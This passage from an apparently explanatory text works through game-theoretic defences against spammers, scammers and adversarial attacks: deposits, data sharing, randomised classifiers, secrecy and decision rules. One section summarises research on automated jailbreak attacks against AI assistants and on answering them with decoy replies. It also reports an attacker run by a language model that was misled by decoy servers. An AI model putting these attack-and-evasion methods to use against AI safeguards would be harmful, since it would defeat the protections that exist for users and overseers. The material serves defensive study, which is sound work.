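In the account-filter example, a spammer makes $1.50 per account at the old threshold. Suppose the e-mail provider takes a $2 deposit for every new account and keeps it if the account sends spam. The spammer then loses $0.50 per account and stops, while a shop that sends no spam eventually gets its deposit back. People who sell ready-made accounts would also have to cover the deposit, so their prices would probably rise. Some honest applicants would still give up when asked for a card number.

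Checking only suspicious cases can be much cheaper than checking everyone. When every applicant had to type in a code, the provider lost 6,000 customers a year, worth $240,000. If only the most suspicious 5% need a code and they give up at the same rate, it loses 300 a year, worth $12,000.

*Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) studies a similar choice. An attacker tries to take over a computer system, and the defender notices only some of the attempts. The defender can reset the system, which removes the attacker but slows the service and may annoy customers. In equilibrium, the defender resets the system only when the estimated probability that the attacker controls it passes a threshold, and the attacker stops probing when that estimate is high enough. In the model, the attacker knows the estimate exactly. A real attacker would have to guess it, but a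 patient one might well learn to keep it just below the threshold.

Sharing attack data mostly hurts attackers who use the same attack on many companies. Suppose a spam template costs $1,000 to write and earns $400 a day at each of four providers. Each provider takes two days on average to detect it, so the spammer earns $3,200. If the providers share what they find, the first detection stops the template everywhere. If detection times are independent and exponentially distributed, this takes half a day on average, and he earns only $800. He may then write a different template for each provider. If these cost $500 each, he makes $300 on each, so sharing has reduced his profit from $2,200 to $1,200 without stopping him.

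Companies may also hold back their own data while using everyone else's, so they may need rewards for accurate reports, as the banks do in Ni and colleagues' model.

### Why a predictable rule can lose to a mixture

Suppose the provider has two spam filters. Adding innocent words always fools one, and putting the text in a picture always fools the other. If the provider always uses the same filter, a spammer who knows which one always gets through. If it picks a filter at random for each message, either trick works only half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) uses two classifiers of this kind to illustrate the case for randomising.

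The mixture helps only if no single trick fools both filters. It also helps less if the spammer can retry easily, since three attempts give him an 87.5% chance of getting at least one message through. And it may treat honest senders inconsistently, for example by blocking a newsletter one week and delivering a nearly identical one the next.

Vorobeychik and Li work out the best way to mix two classifiers. Let p be the probability of using the first one, and Δ the share of inputs on which they disagree. An attacker who designs an input to fool the first classifier always succeeds when the defender uses it. When the defender uses the second, he succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. His overall chance is therefore

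p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ.

If the attacker aims at the second classifier, his chance of success is 1 − pΔ. He chooses the target that gives him the higher chance, so the defender does best by using each classifier half the time, which reduces his chance to 1 − Δ/2. This holds even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other, because a targeted attacker needs only one mistake and both classifiers make some.

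The benefit of mixing two classifiers can be small. If they misjudge 5% and 10% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 15%, so a targeted attack still succeeds at least 92.5% of the time. More accurate classifiers agree more often, which makes the mixture less useful. Vorobeychik and Li take this result as a warning against considering only targeted attacks, not as a reason to use bad classifiers. The calculation assumes that the classifiers disagree about attacks as often as about ordinary inputs.

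When attacks are indiscriminate, as spam often is, the defender usually does best by always using the more accurate classifier. Suppose one classifier misjudges 5% of inputs and the other 10%, and an attack makes either one misjudge 30% of the inputs it would have judged correctly. The total error is then 33.5% for the better classifier, 37% for the worse one and 35.25% if the defender uses each half the time.

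One experiment tested how well an attacker could copy a spam filter. The researchers trained filters on e-mails from the energy company Enron, then trained a simulated attacker's filter on a sample of those filters' decisions. The copies were accurate, especially when both sides used a support vector machine. The researchers then split the features into two sets, trained a filter on each and picked between the two filters at random. This made copying harder, but the advantage shrank with more training data because the two filters became more alike. The experiment didn't measure whether the attacker could use the copy to get more spam through.

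*Randomization matters* (2020) proves, under its own assumptions about the attacker, that some mixture of classifiers beats any single classifier in the worst case. It suggests training a second classifier to resist the best attack on an existing one, then choosing between the two at random. This is consistent with Vorobeychik and Li's advice for spam, because a worst-case attacker, unlike an indiscriminate one, picks the most damaging change to every input.

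A defender can also randomise what a model learns from. Farchi, Shehory and Barash (2019), in *Defending via strategic ML selection*, consider an attacker who tampers with the data. They sort its features into groups, so that any feature in a group can stand in for the others. The defender uses one feature from each group, and the attacker corrupts one from each. Every time they pick the same feature, the defender loses 1. If both choose at random, the expected loss is

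sum over all groups of 1 / (number of features in the group).

The defender loses 1 on average with two groups of two features, but only 0.2 with two groups of ten. These random choices are a Nash equilibrium.

The defence needs features that are interchangeable. To test this, Farchi and colleagues used 1,000 pictures of clothes and other fashion products, each with 784 pixels. A support vector machine using every pixel classified 78.6% of test pictures correctly. When it used only one random pixel from each of 250 to 300 groups, it got about 77% right. The experiment included no attack, so it shows only that this kind of randomisation need not reduce accuracy much.

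If the available models differ in quality, choosing among them with equal odds may no longer be best. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) calculated the odds from a game between several attacks and defences on images. On one set of small photographs, the resulting mixture was 11% more accurate under attack than an equal-odds mixture that used two models at a time, and almost as accurate without an attack.

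### Misleading the attacker

A refusal helps an attacker by showing him that an attempt has failed. Some researchers therefore propose giving him a harmless answer that looks like a success.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, analyse this idea for AI assistants. Attackers have various harmful aims and can disguise their requests in n different ways. The defender has a limited budget, c, and must spend one unit to catch all requests with a particular aim and disguise. In the basic game, the defender does best by spreading its budget evenly over every disguise for the most common aim. If a share q of attackers have that aim, the overall success rate is

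1 − qc/n.

Suppose there are ten disguises, the budget is 2, and 50%, 30% and 20% of attackers pursue three different aims. The success rate is then 90%.

Now the defender makes one disguise appear to work by giving harmless, uninformative answers to requests that use it. All the attackers switch to that disguise, so the defender can use one unit on each of the two most common aims and catch every attacker with those aims. The remaining 20% succeed. In general, if c is a whole number, the equilibrium success rate is 1 minus the combined share of the c most common aims. This rate no longer depends on the number of disguises.

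Wu and colleagues prove that misleading attackers never does worse than the basic defence, and report that it greatly reduced attack success in tests on several language models. But the proof assumes that the attackers stay fooled. In the example, an attacker who saw through the trick and used any other disguise would face no defence.

The game also leaves out honest users. A chemistry student who gets a convincing but useless answer instead of a refusal may not realise anything is wrong. Suppose 10% of flagged requests are honest, and a misleading answer costs an honest user $50 more than a refusal would. The extra cost averages $5 per flagged request, or about $5.56 per malicious request, so misleading attackers is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much more harm per malicious request than refusing does.

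*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) studies attackers who use one program to send requests and another to judge the answers. If 2% of harmful answers get past the assistant's filter and the judging program recognises them all, the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and success is almost certain with enough attempts.

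If the filter instead replaces every harmful answer it catches with a harmless imitation, and the judging program accepts 70% of these imitations, fewer than 3% of the answers the program accepts are genuine. An attacker with time to check only one accepted answer has less than a 3% chance of success, however many requests he sends. If he can check ten, his chance rises to at most about 25%.

The researchers, who work for the technology company Keysight, ran three attack programs against two language models, using 50 harmful requests. With ordinary blocking, between 6% and 20% of the attacks succeeded. With misleading answers, no attacks succeeded in five of the six combinations of program and model, and 2% succeeded in the sixth. One program usually counted a misleading answer as a success and stopped after about 7 attempts instead of 34 or more.

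This works only when attackers can't easily verify whether they succeeded. A scammer can see whether the money has arrived, so platform A couldn't fool him for long. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases. They didn't study the effect on honest users, and they say a clear refusal may sometimes be necessary.

Decoys are less of a risk to honest users, who normally have no reason to open a fake server. In tests reported in *Perry* (2025), an attacker run by a language model stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys, and in none of the 10 trials of each of three decoy strategies. That difference could be chance, but about 90% of the attacker's commands went to decoys, which is better evidence that they fooled it. Decoys also cost money to run, so *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) judges them by how much of the attacker's effort they waste compared with what the defender spends. It reports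 cutting the cost of a decoy session by around 63%, partly by using fixed rules for some of a language model's work.

### Announcing or hiding a defence

Announcing a defence can deter attackers. It also lets honest users prepare for the new rule, challenge mistakes and see that the company takes fraud seriously. Outside researchers can then look for flaws that the company's own testers missed. But attackers may learn how to get past the defence, and visible protection may show them which targets are most valuable. Secrecy delays both, but can lead honest users to guess wrongly what they need to do.

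In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues give an example of when hiding a defence helps. A police station has either one or two patrols, with equal probability, to protect three districts. The police lose 12 if an attack succeeds in district A or B, or 2 if it succeeds in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount. If he attacks a patrolled district, neither side gains or loses.

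The police do better if they hide their second patrol. If they announce their strength and patrol schedule, they lose 6 on average with one patrol and 1.5 with two. If they always hide the second patrol, an attacker who sees one can't tell whether there are two. He still attacks A or B, so the police lose 6 when they have one patrol and nothing when they have two.

Suppose instead that the police gain 8 by catching the attacker in C. If they announce a schedule for two patrols that makes all three districts equally attractive to him, and he chooses C, the police gain 0.5 on average. Announcing is now better, because the police can steer him towards the district where they most want to catch him. Guo and colleagues prove that hiding resources is at least as good as announcing them when one side's gain is always the other's loss. When their interests are less opposed, announcing can be better.

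Deterrence is possible for a similar reason. When a spammer gives up, he saves the cost of the attack and the provider avoids the damage, so both can benefit. A company should therefore lean towards announcing a defence that works even when attackers understand it, makes attacks unprofitable and is hard to withdraw quietly. Secrecy makes more sense when attackers could easily change whatever the defence detects, can't test it cheaply and have little time. Secrecy won't last if attackers can see thousands of decisions and train a copy of the classifier on them.

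A company can also announce that it uses decoys without saying where they are. Soosahabi and Namsani cite earlier research in which merely believing that a system contained decoys could deter attackers. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to separate this effect from that of the decoys themselves. The experiment involved over 130 professional testers and varied both whether the network used deception and whether the testers were told about it.

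Keeping a defence secret can be better for everyone else even when announcing it is better for the company. In the two-platform example, suppose only A adopts the stricter filter. If A announces it, the attackers all move to B, where 60,000 scams a year succeed. If A hides it and the attackers don't notice, they continue to divide their attempts evenly, and scams succeed at a rate of 10,000 a year on A and 30,000 on B. Secrecy prevents a third of successful scams while it lasts, but A does better by announcing the filter, because it then has no scams.

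### Three decision rules

Platform A still has to decide whether to adopt the filter without knowing what share of scams the filter will stop once attackers adapt. Suppose A considers three possible long-run stopping rates and assumes that B will make the same choice as A. If A makes no change, it gains nothing. At each stopping rate, the regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result A could have had.

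| Stopping rate | Yearly gain from the stricter filter | Regret if A adopts it | Regret if A makes no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −$0.54m | $0.54m | $0 |
| 80% | $0.46m | $0 | $0.46m |
| 90% | $2.46m | $0 | $2.46m |

- **Highest expected gain.** If the three rates are equally likely, the filter gains A about $0.79 million a year on average, so A adopts it.
- **Best worst case.** The filter could lose A $0.54 million a year, while making no change loses nothing, so A rejects it.
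- **Smallest maximum regret.** The largest regret is $0.54 million with the filter and $2.46 million without it, so A adopts it.

Expected gain uses the most information, but it depends on the probabilities assigned to the three rates. If 80% and 90% remain equally likely, A should adopt the filter unless the probability that the rate is 70% exceeds 73%. A test that revealed the true rate in advance would let A avoid the annual loss of $0.54 million at 70%. If all three rates are equally likely, the test is worth up to $0.54 million / 3 = $180,000 a year.

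Choosing the defence with the best worst case suits a company that couldn't survive the worst result, but a platform facing a loss of $0.54 million probably would survive it. The choice also suits a game in which an opponent can choose the worst result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) recommends a randomised threshold partly because it limits the largest loss an attacker can cause, even if he behaves irrationally.

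The regret rule needs no probabilities, but its result depends on which possibilities A includes. If A leaves out the 90% rate, the largest regret is $0.54 million with the filter and $0.46 million without it, so going without the filter is now the better choice under this rule. The expected gain also falls to −$0.04 million. The case for the filter therefore depends on whether it has a realistic chance of driving attackers out of the market.

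The choice depends just as much on the assumption that B copies A. If B adopts the filter whatever A does, A does better with the filter than without it at all three stopping rates, so adopting it is the better choice under every rule.

### Private gain and total harm

Even a good decision for A can increase total harm. The next table compares each result with the starting point, in millions of dollars a year.

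| | A's gain | B's gain | Combined gain | Successful scams a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A tightens | 2.46 | −3.00 | −0.54 | 60,000 |
| Both tighten, 70% stopped | −0.54 | −0.36 | −0.90 | 60,000 |
| Both tighten, 80% stopped | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 40,000 |
| Both tighten, 90% stopped | 2.46 | 2.64 | 5.10 | 0 |

When only A tightens its filter, A gains because its scams move to B, but the two platforms together lose the profit from the users who leave A. The number of successful scams doesn't change.

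The combined gain also leaves out the cost to honest users themselves. When both platforms tighten, they wrongly block 15,000 more honest users. At a stopping rate of 80%, the combined gain of $1.10 million disappears if each wrongful block costs the user more than about $73.

An agreement can help when a change would benefit the two platforms combined but leave one worse off. At a stopping rate of 75%, B gains $0.14 million if both tighten and A loses $0.04 million, so B could pay A enough to make the change worthwhile for both. At 70%, both would gain by agreeing to keep their old filters, but a competition authority might object.

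Regulation can change the choice when companies don't bear the full cost of attacks. Suppose customers bear half of all scam losses. At a stopping rate of 80%, A then saves $0.5 million on scams when both platforms tighten, but loses $0.54 million from departing users, so it would reject a filter that prevents 20,000 scams a year across the two platforms. If a regulator made the platforms repay customers in full, both would gain from the filter.

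Agreements and regulations work less well if they leave out targets that attackers could switch to. If a third platform keeps the old filter, attackers can all move there. Platforms A and B would then report no scams, although just as many people might be losing money. An agreement also needs inspections or penalties if companies would gain by quietly loosening their safeguards.

Requiring every company to use the same filter is also risky, because an attacker who gets past it at one company can get past it at all of them. A regulator could instead set a limit on the number of successful scams and let each company choose its own defence. The regulator would then have to check the companies' figures, because companies would have a reason to undercount the scams their defences missed.
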